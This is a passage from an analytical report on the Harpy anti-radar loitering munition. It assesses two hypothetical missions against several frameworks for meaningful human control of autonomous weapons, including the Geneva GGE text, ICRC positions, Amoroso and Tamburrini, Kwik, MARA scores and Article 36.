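Delegates later discussed an exception for weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets that people had chosen. It was meant to exempt ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, but an owner of Harpy might try to claim it for a mission where the commander has one radar in mind. Ireland considered the exception a loophole. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer and farther a weapon operates, which is the same concern raised by Harpy's loiter time.

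On the last day the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, closed most of this loophole. According to the United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that the exception does not cover a class of targets if the weapon itself chooses among them. He added that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. Harpy's library is such a class, and Harpy can choose within it on any mission, so both invented missions fall under the rules.

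### The operative words

The GGE on LAWS would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of armed conflict already requires. There is no ban on targeting people. For everything else, the December text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, and lists measures that states *should* take:

- **Targets, time and geography:** make sure users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
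- **Stopping the weapon:** make sure it "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism such as self-destruction.
- **Place and target:** limit operation "to a defined perimeter" and use to "military objects", to reduce the danger to civilians.

The tight mission passes all of these. It has a small perimeter, a short duration, one type of target and one strike. Harpy can't be switched off without a link, but the "and/or" means self-destruction is enough. The December text doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon.

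The wide mission is hard to grade because it also formally has limits on area (a 50 km box) and time (six hours). The verdict depends on whether those limits let the commander "adequately" anticipate the effects. They probably don't, since a radar could stop on any street in two towns. But a commander could answer that radar crews prefer open ground, and the text contains no number that would settle the argument. The ICRC's delegate confirmed in the September debate on these measures that they set no maximum area or time, according to the United Nations transcript.

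So the Geneva text rules out the wide mission only as far as existing law does. It would make the commander's failure easier to describe, but it adds little to what a careful military lawyer would already ask.

The July draft dropped the December text's limit to "military objects". The ICRC asked states to restore it in a stricter form, as a limit to military objectives by nature. Its August 2026 working paper described the December limit in those terms, although the December wording is vaguer.

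An air-defence radar qualifies as a target under any version. The versions would differ on the airport's civilian radar in the wide mission, which could become a military objective if the enemy air force began to use it. Under the ICRC's limit, the crew could not add that radar to Harpy's library. Without the limit they might, and Harpy would then keep searching for it after the air force had stopped using it.

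The working paper also shows how the ICRC's priorities had shifted by 2026. It called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and proposed two new paragraphs, one banning weapons that target people and one restoring the limit on targets, but none on supervision. The tight mission would still pass with both additions.

A statement by the ICRC's delegate in September helps to explain this. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said that the law of armed conflict requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Someone who sends Harpy to an empty desert for twenty minutes largely controls its effects without controlling the aircraft. The statement concerned existing law, so it doesn't withdraw the 2021 proposal for new law, but it makes the supervision requirement look less absolute.

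### Who resisted limits on time and area

China objected most directly. Its delegate described the wording on scale, duration and geographical scope as "quite limiting" and asked the group to keep only the types of targets. This would be a large change for Harpy, because both missions pass the limit on targets and the limits on time and area separate them.

Israel, where IAI makes Harpy, wanted to weaken the whole list, not time and area in particular. Its delegate described the measures as practical tools for particular circumstances, asked for the words "where appropriate", and suggested deleting or heavily qualifying the examples. Israel considers that human judgement can be exercised through system design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. The delegate didn't mention Harpy, but this describes quite well how a crew controls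 it.

Israel's delegate said the United States and South Korea also regarded the list as optional. Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Russia went further at a meeting later that month. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

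Other delegations tried to make the rules firmer. The ICRC insisted that every measure was compulsory, even if the details varied from case to case. Pakistan didn't want states to be able to pick which measures to apply. Nigeria and Norway asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which he had removed from his latest proposal.

Ireland's proposal mattered most for a weapon with no link to its operator. It would require people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Taken literally, this would make both Harpy missions unlawful from the moment of launch. Singapore replied that no human could intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return.

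Norway offered a milder reading, probably the most useful idea in the debate for grading Harpy. On this reading, someone must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one. A judgement made at launch may well stay valid for twenty minutes over empty desert, so the lack of a communications link does no harm there. But if Harpy spends six hours over two towns, circumstances will almost certainly change. The duty to take constant care of civilians then calls for a reassessment, and without a link nobody could act on the result.

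By the last day, the text referred to "control and human judgment". Israel had supported this order because the older phrase, "human judgment and control", could suggest continuing control over the weapon. Norway already considered the older phrase a major concession and was sceptical of reversing it. In the United Nations transcript of the later meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

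One of the deleted paragraphs would have told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Deleting it probably makes no difference to Harpy's exports, because the paragraph would not have covered a weapon that is lawful on at least some missions.

### Stricter or looser than the 2020 report?

The grades in the last two rows are derived from the wording of each document.

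| | 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report | ICRC position, 2021 | Geneva text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Narrow profile, stable military status | Limits, such as military by nature | "Military objects" |
| Time and area | Strict limits, no figures | Limits, no figures | Limits, no figures |
| Civilians nearby | Keep them away or add other controls | Limits, such as none present | Reduce the likelihood of harm |
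| Supervision | Usually, with narrow exceptions | Required | Not required |
| Wide mission | Fail | Fail | Probable fail |
| Tight mission | Narrow pass | Fail on a plain reading | Pass |

The ICRC helped to write the 2020 report and cites it as a basis for its own position, yet within a year it had become stricter than the report because the two documents had different purposes. The 2020 report worked out how much control a user needs in different circumstances, so it could allow exceptions. In 2021 the ICRC was proposing new law, partly to meet ethical concerns that it thought existing law did not fully address.

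The Geneva text is looser than both, especially on supervision. Under the 2020 report, a user who gives up supervision has to compensate with tighter limits elsewhere. The Geneva text doesn't require this, so the user only has to show that the Harpy's effects are foreseeable and limited, whether or not anyone supervises it.

### What states decided in November 2026

The group's final report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the report as an agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining and using these weapons. The group recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide how to continue the work.

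Many governments wanted to go straight to a treaty. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Halfway through the conference, the coalition reported that 98 states supported legally binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference nevertheless ended without a mandate to negotiate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The two accounts are compatible, because under a consensus rule one objector can block a mandate. Talks will continue until 2028. Until states agree on binding rules, an army that sends Harpy on either mission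 must comply only with the existing law of armed conflict and its own government's policy.

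## Amoroso and Tamburrini: the required control depends on the context

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law in Cagliari, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology in Naples, have proposed requiring different amounts of control in different circumstances. This could reconcile Ireland's demand for control throughout an operation with Singapore's objection about split-second air defence.

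In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Harpy by name, unlike the SIPRI–ICRC report and the treaty drafts. They judge the weapon but do not grade particular missions, so the grades for the wide and tight missions are again derived from their criteria.

### Three roles that people must keep

The scheme starts from three common objections to autonomous weapons. Each objection gives people a role that they must not hand over:

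- **Fail-safe actor.** Autonomous weapons may break the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so a person must be able to prevent unlawful harm. Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may make some that a soldier would easily avoid.
- **Accountability attractor.** If a weapon does something that would be a war crime had a soldier done it, a court must be able to hold someone responsible.
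- **Moral agency enactor.** People, not machines, must take the decisions that affect the life, physical integrity and property of those caught up in a war, including enemy soldiers.

The moral agency role is the most disputed. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a hunting lion, which does not disrespect its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the comparison treats a decision to kill as only a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the value of the life at stake.

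All three human roles are hard to fill when Harpy has no data link. Nobody can act as a fail-safe after launch. Any criminal charge would have to rest on decisions made before launch, possibly hours before the strike. And the weapon itself selects the radar, whose crew its warhead can kill.

### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted their five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The anti-radar examples in the table are not theirs.

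| Level | Who does what | An attack on a radar at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A pilot picks a radar and fires a missile at it |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Software lists the radars it has detected and an operator picks one |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | A loitering weapon finds a radar and waits for permission |
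| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto | A loitering weapon dives unless its operator stops it |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks, following goals that people set at planning or activation | Harpy without a link |

If the enemy jams the link, an L3 weapon holds its fire because it can't receive permission, while an L4 weapon attacks because it can't receive a veto. Around air defences, where jamming is likely, a veto may therefore give humans much less control than a requirement to approve.

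### How the if-then rules work

The required level of human control comes from "bridge rules", which connect general principles to particular weapons and uses. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission under three headings, and the "then" part sets the level. *What* covers whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether people have already identified its targets, and whether those targets contain people. *Where* covers the surroundings, above all the presence of civilians. *How* covers abilities that make a weapon harder to predict or control.

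One of their example rules requires a person to supervise a weapon and be able to override its choices (L4) if the weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting.

Unless states have agreed on an exception, every weapon needs L1 or L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest how states should draw up the exceptions:

- L4 is acceptable only for weapons that purely defend against objects.
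- L3 may be enough for deliberate targeting, meaning attacks on targets that people have chosen in advance. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- L3 may also be enough for attacks on people or crewed objects in a "fully structured" place, such as the high seas or a desert with no civilians.
- Loitering, machine learning and swarming are reasons to go back up to L1 or L2.
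- L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, apart from one narrow exception for tight limits on space and time.

### Placing the two missions

The levels in this matrix are derived from those suggestions.

| | Wide mission | Tight mission |
|---|---|---|
| **What:** purpose | Offensive, so L4 is not enough | Offensive, so L4 is not enough |
| **What:** targeting | Dynamic, as nobody has located a radar: L1–L2 | Nearly deliberate, as sensors have just located one: L3 |
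| **What:** people in the target | Probably a crew | Probably a crew |
| **Where** | Two towns and an airport: L1–L2 | Empty desert: L3 |
| **How** | Six hours of loitering, a strong reason for L1–L2 | Twenty minutes of loitering, a weaker reason for L1–L2 |
| Lowest acceptable level | L2 | L3, unless the narrow exception applies |
| Actual level | L5 | L5 |

The wide mission isn't close to passing. It would need a person to choose each target, and Harpy has nobody even to approve one.

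The tight mission could qualify for L3 either because sensors have located the radar or because the desert is empty. But Amoroso and Tamburrini use a desert without civilians as an example, and even there they want someone to approve attacks on crewed targets, in case soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. They mention the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea, as a weapon that could work in such a setting. Nobody can approve an attack by a Harpy without a link, so the tight mission fails unless the exception to the ban on L5 applies.

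The suggested exception for deserts covers attacks on people and crewed objects but doesn't mention empty objects. Some radars have no one inside, because their crews work from a shelter some distance away. Read literally, the exception leaves offensive attacks on these radars under the stricter default. Amoroso and Tamburrini can't have intended that, and they would presumably accept L3 there too.

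A mission over one of the towns still needs L1 or L2, even if it lasts only twenty minutes. A six-hour mission over the small desert box needs at least L3, and the long loitering is a reason to require more human control. The SIPRI–ICRC criteria could allow that desert mission to run unsupervised, but an unsupervised mission would almost certainly not meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirements.

### The published verdict on Harpy NG

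Amoroso and Tamburrini call Harpy NG an "exemplary case" of a weapon that already raises the problems of autonomy. They object to its combination of a search lasting up to nine hours and "limited perceptual-discrimination capacities", especially where civilians may suddenly appear. They contrast its "ethically and legally problematic" kind of autonomy with the less problematic kind in Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells.

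Amoroso and Tamburrini don't call Harpy unlawful or assign it a level, but it meets their definition of L5 because it attacks on the basis of goals that its crew sets before launch. Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, but not every mission lasts that long. The published criticism therefore fits the wide mission much better than the tight one.

Boulanin and colleagues treated simple software as an advantage. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the "relatively simple" Harpy NG to show that a weapon can cause concern without advanced artificial intelligence. These views are compatible, since a weapon can be easy to understand and still unable to detect a school.

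### When a radar moves next to a hospital

The main argument behind the verdict concerns what it means to control an outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini take a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who calls this "robust tracking control". A commander controls an outcome if:

1. there is an order the commander can give;
2. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
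3. if the commander didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in those situations.

The outcome may be a probability, so a weapon that sometimes misses doesn't automatically fail the test. But commanders can rely on it only if they are confident that the real battlefield resembles their picture of it. Their confidence should fall as that picture becomes less complete or certain.

For Harpy, the relevant outcome might be that the weapon very probably destroys any listed radar that transmits in the search area, and harms no civilians. In the tight mission, this happens only if the commander launches, and launching is enough as long as the desert is as empty as the commander thinks. In the wide mission, a radar might be beside houses, and the same order would then lead to a very different outcome.

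Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of an enemy who quickly moves a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to the neighbourhood of a school or hospital. Suppose a radar is in a field when Harpy takes off on the wide mission. Two hours later its crew drives it into a town, parks beside a hospital and switches it on. The signal matches Harpy's library exactly as it did in the field, so Harpy dives. Nothing has malfunctioned and the radar is still a military objective, but the proportionality judgement made at launch was based on the radar's location in the field.

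The radar's crew may not have meant to use the hospital as a shield, since crews move mobile radars to avoid attack. Even if they did, the attacker would still have to take the patients into account.

The relocated radar example depends on the search area as well as the loiter time. A truck averaging 40 km/h crosses the 50 km box in an hour and a quarter, which leaves plenty of time to set up the radar in either town. In the tight mission, the same truck could cover about 13 km in twenty minutes and easily leave the 5 km box, but Harpy would then find nothing and destroy itself. Even with six hours over the small desert box, Harpy couldn't follow a radar to a hospital outside it. The example is therefore a very good argument against long searches over populated areas, but a weak one against long searches over small empty areas, where herders or a passing convoy would be the greater worry.

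Relocation also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A commander could say that the radar was in a field at launch and that nobody could have known it would move. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law requires intent or knowledge, so courts might not convict anyone for a strike that would be a crime if a person had aimed it. They don't think making the state pay compensation would solve this, because compensation repairs damage but doesn't condemn or punish anyone as criminal law does.

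The excuse is weaker for Harpy than for a weapon with unpredictable software. Anyone who sends Harpy over two towns for six hours knows that radars can move and that the seeker can't detect hospitals. But they know only that there is a risk of harm, and a court might not convict them unless they knew the harm would happen.

### Does the narrow exception save the tight mission?

In their 2021 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini write that L5 may be acceptable if limits on space and time are so severe that they make targeting decisions "reliably traceable to human operators". An earlier version for a campaign group of scientists, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), required decisions to be "entirely and reliably traceable". A shorter version, *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), has no exception for L5. The 2021 article is therefore the most favourable of the three for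 Harpy.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figures for what counts as severe. Twenty minutes and 25 square kilometres sound severe, but the best guide is how they treat two other attacks.

In one case, an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a group of tanks they have already identified. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the operator chose the targets, even though each missile might seem to choose its own, because the order amounts to "Destroy that specific line of enemy tanks". They count this as L1, the highest level of control.

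In the other, a British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" that the operator has drawn on the map. Brimstone can't loiter and would be wasted if the box held no valid targets, so the operator must be convinced that there are some. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link in the chain of decisions, because the missile chooses which object to hit. They call this a borderline case and advise against making an exception for it.

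The tight mission falls between these two attacks:

| | Salvo at a line of tanks | Tight Harpy mission | Brimstone in a kill box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user knows | Which tanks are the targets | One radar was there minutes ago | Valid targets are probably there |
| Who picks the object | The user | Harpy, from the types in its library | Brimstone |
| Loitering | No | Twenty minutes | No |
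| Authors' view | L1 | None published | Not a good candidate for an exception |

A commander who knows about a particular radar has an advantage over the Brimstone operator. If that radar is the only one in the box, "destroy that radar" is close to the order about the tanks. But Harpy doesn't distinguish the radar the commander meant from others of a listed type. Another could be sitting silently a few kilometres away and switch on first. Harpy would then attack it, and the commander would not have chosen that target. Loitering makes this more likely because it gives a silent radar time to switch on.

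The tight mission therefore probably fails, though only just. Its commander could improve the case by shrinking the box and removing every radar type except the one the sensors detected. With enough narrowing, the order would pick out a single object and Harpy would be carrying out a human choice, but the mission would then arguably count as L1. If even a missile that cannot loiter is excluded, it is hard to think of an offensive L5 attack the exception would allow.

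Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite Brimstone's history as evidence that even the users of such weapons dispute whether offensive autonomy is acceptable. An earlier version worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a version that would let a person select the target with a laser. Their inference is fair but limited, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, and a force fighting insurgents among civilians has more reason for caution than one attacking a radar in a desert.

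Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology, writing in *Ethics and Information Technology* (2025), argues against a general exclusion of weapons without live oversight. He holds that limits set in advance on the operation and the targets can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control. On this view, the tight mission could well be acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this principle, since they allow an exception, so the disagreement is about how much a commander must know before launch. Requiring the commander to identify each target individually seems too strict when every object in the box that could trigger Harpy is an air-defence radar and nobody else is nearby. However, advance limits still would not protect a wounded radar crew.

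### Why Iron Dome gets more freedom

Iron Dome also picks targets by matching sensor data to a type of object, and has far less time than the Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini nevertheless consider L4 potentially sufficient for it, because it defends against objects and a person can override it. A rocket in flight has no crew who might surrender and can't stop beside a hospital, although debris from an interception can fall on one.

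This makes purpose more important than in the other frameworks. If Harpy had a reliable link and a supervisor with a veto, it would meet the supervision requirement in the ICRC's 2021 position, which Amoroso and Tamburrini interpret as roughly L4 for weapons aimed at objects. It wouldn't meet their own requirement, because it attacks radars in enemy territory. A person would have to approve each strike even over the desert, and choose the target when Harpy is over the towns.

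Harpy is not defensive in the way Iron Dome is, because it searches for a target instead of responding to a projectile already on its way. Destroying a radar does protect friendly aircraft, but almost any attack protects somebody, so the restriction to defensive systems would lose its purpose if that were enough to qualify.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give two further reasons not to rely on vetoes for offensive weapons. People tend to trust a machine's choice too much when their only task is to override it. And as weapons become faster, people have less time to veto an attack, until their supervision is a formality. The second reason hardly applies to Harpy, which is slow, but overtrust could easily affect someone who watches it attack the correct type of radar many times in a row.

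### Should the answer depend on what states agree to?

The default of L1 or L2 applies until states agree otherwise. One objection is that an agreement between states can't change whether a mission endangers civilians. States could agree to exempt Harpy because several of them own it, or refuse to exempt a harmless weapon because of an unrelated quarrel.

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer part of this by limiting what states may agree to. An exception is justified only if the lower level of control still lets people fulfil all three roles. States would have to notify each other of the exceptions they want and give legal and ethical reasons for them. Agreement is therefore necessary for an exception but not enough to justify it.

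They defend the default as a precaution. They argue that nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave in war, so the risk of being wrong should fall on those who want less human control. Their main complaint about the ICRC's 2021 proposal is that it has no comparable default for weapons outside its two bans. They also reject leaving the matter to national weapons reviews, because states use different criteria and can change them. For example, senior American officials can override the restrictions in their department's policy.

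This is a good reason to treat the absence of agreement as a refusal. That default doesn't help if states agree to an exception for the wrong reasons, since no higher authority can strike it down. The default would also matter a great deal in a forum that works by consensus, because one state could prevent Harpy's launch by blocking an exception, whereas today one state can protect Harpy by blocking a new restriction.

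To reach that position, states would first have to adopt the default, and the November 2026 conference didn't even agree to negotiate a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini anticipated this kind of trouble and mention a separate treaty, like the one banning anti-personnel mines, as an alternative. States that own Harpy could decline to join it. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the possibility of exceptions would attract countries that want to keep systems such as Iron Dome, but it does little to attract owners of Harpy, which the authors single out as a problem.

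### Kwik: control as a chain of decisions

For *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, collected what states, organisations and scholars had written about meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021 and looked for common elements. The result is a chain that follows the way armed forces plan an attack. Kwik doesn't assess Harpy, so the following application is derived from the framework.

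The chain starts with **awareness**. The person who decides to launch must understand the weapon, the place, and how they will affect each other, including how the enemy may interfere. In the wide mission, the commander may understand the weapon well enough, but not the place.

The next step is **weaponeering**, the military term for choosing the right means to produce an effect on a target. Kwik considers this the most powerful form of control because the commander can decide not to use the weapon at all. A commander who can't find out enough about the two towns should choose another means.

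**Context control** covers the limits that the commander sets on a chosen weapon. These limits can apply to its settings, such as the types of target, or to its operation, such as the area and the time. Kwik gives the example of limiting how long a loitering munition stays in the air, since the chance of failure or unintended harm grows with time. Context control can also include a live link to an operator.

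**Predictability** and **accountability** come last, as results of the earlier steps. A commander who understands Harpy and restricts it well can predict what it will do. If the commander launches it recklessly anyway, Kwik sees no accountability gap, because the launch and the poor choice of limits caused the violation. This directly challenges Amoroso and Tamburrini, and it is fairly persuasive for Harpy because the commander chose the area and the hours and knew what the seeker can't detect. The argument is stronger on who caused the harm than on criminal intent, since recklessness may not be enough for a war crime that requires intent or knowledge.

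Because the steps form a chain, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, someone who understands a weapon poorly can restrict it much more. The tight mission does well on this reasoning because it combines fresh information with strict limits, but the commander ought to reject the wide mission at the weaponeering stage because its information is poor and its limits are loose. However, Kwik sets no thresholds, and a determined commander could claim to have considered each step.

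The lack of a link is harder to grade because Kwik found that sources disagree outright on whether live control is necessary, and he leaves the question open. In comments published with *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a reviewer praised the article but found its author "very reluctant" to express an opinion on the real controversies. This leaves Harpy's result unsettled, because the tight mission passes if a link is optional, but both missions fail if it is compulsory.

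### Harpy's score: 80 out of 170

In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015) tried to give weapons systems a numerical score, which neither scheme does. The German Foreign Office funded the work. They rated eleven real, planned or imaginary systems on fourteen characteristics, with up to 10 points for each. Three characteristics closely linked to autonomy count twice, which makes the maximum 170. Higher scores mean more autonomy and military capability, and hence more risk.

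This is the published score for Harpy:

| Group | Characteristics | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Range 5, time active 3, speed 5 | 13 |
| Armament | Weapon range 5, kill radius 5, number of strikes 1 | 11 |
| Human relevance | Lack of human control 9 | 9 |
| Information processing | Sensor coverage 4, sensor types 2, navigation 3, target recognition 3 | 12 |
| Exposure to hacking | Reach of link 7, directionality 8, encryption 5 | 20 |
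| Double weighting | Lack of human control 9, navigation 3, target recognition 3 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **80 (47.1%)** |

Harpy came sixth of the eleven systems. An imaginary robot insect scored 90, the crewed Eurofighter jet 83, the Reaper drone 72 and the Phalanx ship-defence gun 61. The anti-personnel mine came last with 42, although it was the only system with the maximum score for lack of human control. Dickow and colleagues stress that a low score doesn't make mines harmless.

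Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that any system scoring 50 per cent (85 points) or more deserves a closer look at whether to regulate it. Harpy falls just short. They call the threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary" and describe their ratings as estimates that others should improve, so a score below it isn't an approval of Harpy.

Amoroso and Tamburrini find 50 per cent plausible partly because no weapon in service reaches it, which matches a common belief that lethal autonomous weapons don't exist yet. This reasoning is circular for Harpy, which already meets the definition of such weapons that they quote.

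Some of the individual ratings also look wrong. Harpy gets 3 points for time active, which on the authors' scale means ten to sixty minutes, but it can search for hours and should get 4. It gets 9 points for human control, which means that a person can still abort the whole mission. Nobody can do that without a link, so this rating should be 10, and it counts twice in the total. These two changes raise the total to 83, level with the Eurofighter and two points below the threshold.

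A weapon without a radio link gives hackers much less to attack. If Harpy got the same exposure ratings as Phalanx, whose connections are wired, it would lose 8 points for exposure and gain only 2 for the loss of human control. Cutting off the operator would then lower Harpy's risk score by 6 points. Amoroso and Tamburrini would draw the opposite conclusion, since without a link nobody can approve or veto an attack.

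The formula is even less useful for comparing missions, because it rates weapons and has no entry for their surroundings. If one enters the length of each search as the time active, twenty minutes scores 3 points and six hours scores 4. The two towns and the airport add nothing, so the wide mission would score only one point higher out of 170, although it ranks as far more dangerous under every other scheme so far.

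The numbers are more useful for comparing designs, such as a single drone and a swarm, than for deciding whether people have enough control. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow, who helped write the study, urged the German government to define "human control" first if it wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

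## Campaign groups: radar signals as targets, and whether a line has been crossed

Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons, began defining human control three years before Dahlmann and Dickow asked the German government to do so. The group coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and is a founding member of the coalition Stop Killer Robots. It appears to have published no assessment of Harpy, so this report derives the grades for the two missions from the group's criteria.

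### Four elements of control, and one attack at a time

Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any useful sense. Control therefore has to be substantial, and Article 36 proposes four elements of it:

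- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability

Each element has to reach a sufficient level, but Article 36 sets no thresholds. It offers the phrase as a way to organise the debate.

Much of the 2016 paper is about what the word "attack" covers. The law requires people to judge each attack, and one attack may include several strikes on several objects. But an attack must have some limit in space and time, because otherwise a commander could approve a large operation with a single decision even if individual strikes within it broke the law. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of the word in this way.

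The wide mission is a good example of such stretching, because its commander has no specific attack to judge. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) adds that users shouldn't merge several distinct military objectives into one, and "the enemy's radars in this region" looks very much like such a merger. The tight mission's objective is a single radar.

Article 36 also insists that a machine not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Harpy can strike only once, which helps it comply, but it would violate this rule if it broke off a dive on one radar and then dived on another.

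When surroundings are equally complex, a larger area and a longer search mean less control. One reason, which the other frameworks also give, is that people and objects move. Article 36 adds that the commander's intention may change after launch. If a ceasefire began three hours into the wide mission, or friendly troops captured a radar and switched it on to see how it works, Harpy would still attack. The commander would no longer want that attack, even though the seeker had identified the radar correctly and no civilian was nearby.

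| Element | Wide mission | Tight mission |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Simple, but error rate not public | Simple, but error rate not public |
| Outcome sought | Vague: any listed radar | Clear: the radar just detected |
| Knowledge of the context | Fail | Probable pass |
| Timely judgement | Fail | Pass |
| Potential for timely intervention | Fail | None, though it may not be needed |
| Accountability | Doubtful | Pass |
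| Overall | Fail | Narrow pass |

The tight mission's grade depends on how strictly one reads the element of intervention. Article 36 lists a potential for timely intervention among its elements and cites the legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. On a strict reading, any Harpy without a link fails. But when Article 36 explains the element, it says only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period, which probably means longer than twenty minutes.

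In this scheme, accountability extends beyond the commander to those who build and maintain the technology and those who supply the information. For Harpy, that should include whoever compiles the library of signals. An analyst who enters a signal as hostile makes part of the targeting decision, perhaps years before the launch, and would be a natural person to question after a strike on the wrong radar.

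Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns the four elements into questions for the lawyers who review new weapons. Reviewers should ask what the weapon reports back to its commander, whether that is enough to judge if it should continue, and whether the commander can switch it off or change its settings. Without a link, Harpy reports nothing, so its commander cannot judge whether it should continue, and cannot switch it off or change its settings. Reviewers should also consider the answers together, so that a weapon with a broad target profile gets a smaller area and less time than one with a narrow profile. The search area and time Harpy's users can justify therefore depend partly on how narrow its profile is.

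### How a signal comes to stand for a radar

*Target profiles*, by Richard Moyes, divides weapons into two broad groups. A person using a gun or an ordinary bomb decides where and when to apply force, while a person using a mine or an autonomous weapon decides only *what* it will strike, and describes that target in terms a sensor can measure.

The description never fits the intended targets perfectly. An army lays an anti-personnel mine to hit enemy soldiers, but the mine's profile may be "more than 10 kg of pressure", which also covers children and cattle. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kg, but researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down that hard. Moyes pictures two overlapping circles, one for the things the user wants to hit and one for the things that match the profile. The danger comes from things that are in the second circle but not the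 first.

Harpy's target profile matches its intended targets well by comparison. A radar's pulses carry far more information than weight on a pressure plate or heat from an engine, and few objects produce similar signals by accident. The profile is a list fixed before launch, so it would not fall under Article 36's proposed prohibition on profiles that change while the weapon is in use. An air-defence radar is also military by nature, whereas an enemy soldier can stop being a lawful target by surrendering.

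A target profile can be even narrower than Harpy's, which covers types of radar. Moyes mentions torpedoes and other systems that recognise sound, and imagines one programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships.

He also puts weapons in a separate group if a person has selected the particular signal, and gives certain radar-guided missiles as an example. A pilot who picks one transmission and fires an anti-radiation missile at it would fit. Harpy's crew chooses types of signal before the seeker has received any, so it belongs with the weapons that strike a "what". The tight mission comes close to the boundary between the two groups, but Harpy could still select a different radar of a listed type.

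### Which radars match?

Sources describe Harpy's library in two incompatible ways. According to Defense Update, the library lists hostile emitters, and Harpy attacks those that match. Sharkey (2012) writes in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that Harpy checks whether a radar is friendly and dives on it if it isn't. Under the first account, Harpy would leave unknown radars alone, but under Sharkey's it would attack any of them, including an airport's.

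Defense Update's version is more plausible because it gives more technical detail and fits a weapon that ranks threats. A news report by Common Dreams (2013) goes further than Sharkey and describes Harpy as destroying "anything picked up by radar detection". This is wrong because Harpy carries no radar and instead detects signals from other radars.

Even a list of hostile types leaves several ways to hit the wrong thing.

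Some countries use the same long-range radar for air defence and civilian air traffic. Such a radar may be a lawful target because of its military use, but unlike a missile battery's radar, it isn't military by nature, and destroying it could endanger airliners. The commander would have to weigh that danger before adding this type of radar to the Harpy's target library.

A civilian radar may use frequencies and pulses similar to those of a target radar. Harpy NG's seeker covers lower bands than the original's did, and air-traffic radars also work in low bands, so the newer weapon may pick up more civilian signals. It doesn't necessarily attack them, but the signal library and the seeker's unpublished error rate matter more as a result.

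A radar's type doesn't show who owns it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have both operated the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. In a war like theirs, a Harpy programmed to attack an S-300 radar could hit one belonging to the side that launched it or, near a border, one belonging to a neutral country. Neither radar would be a lawful target, even though both would be military.

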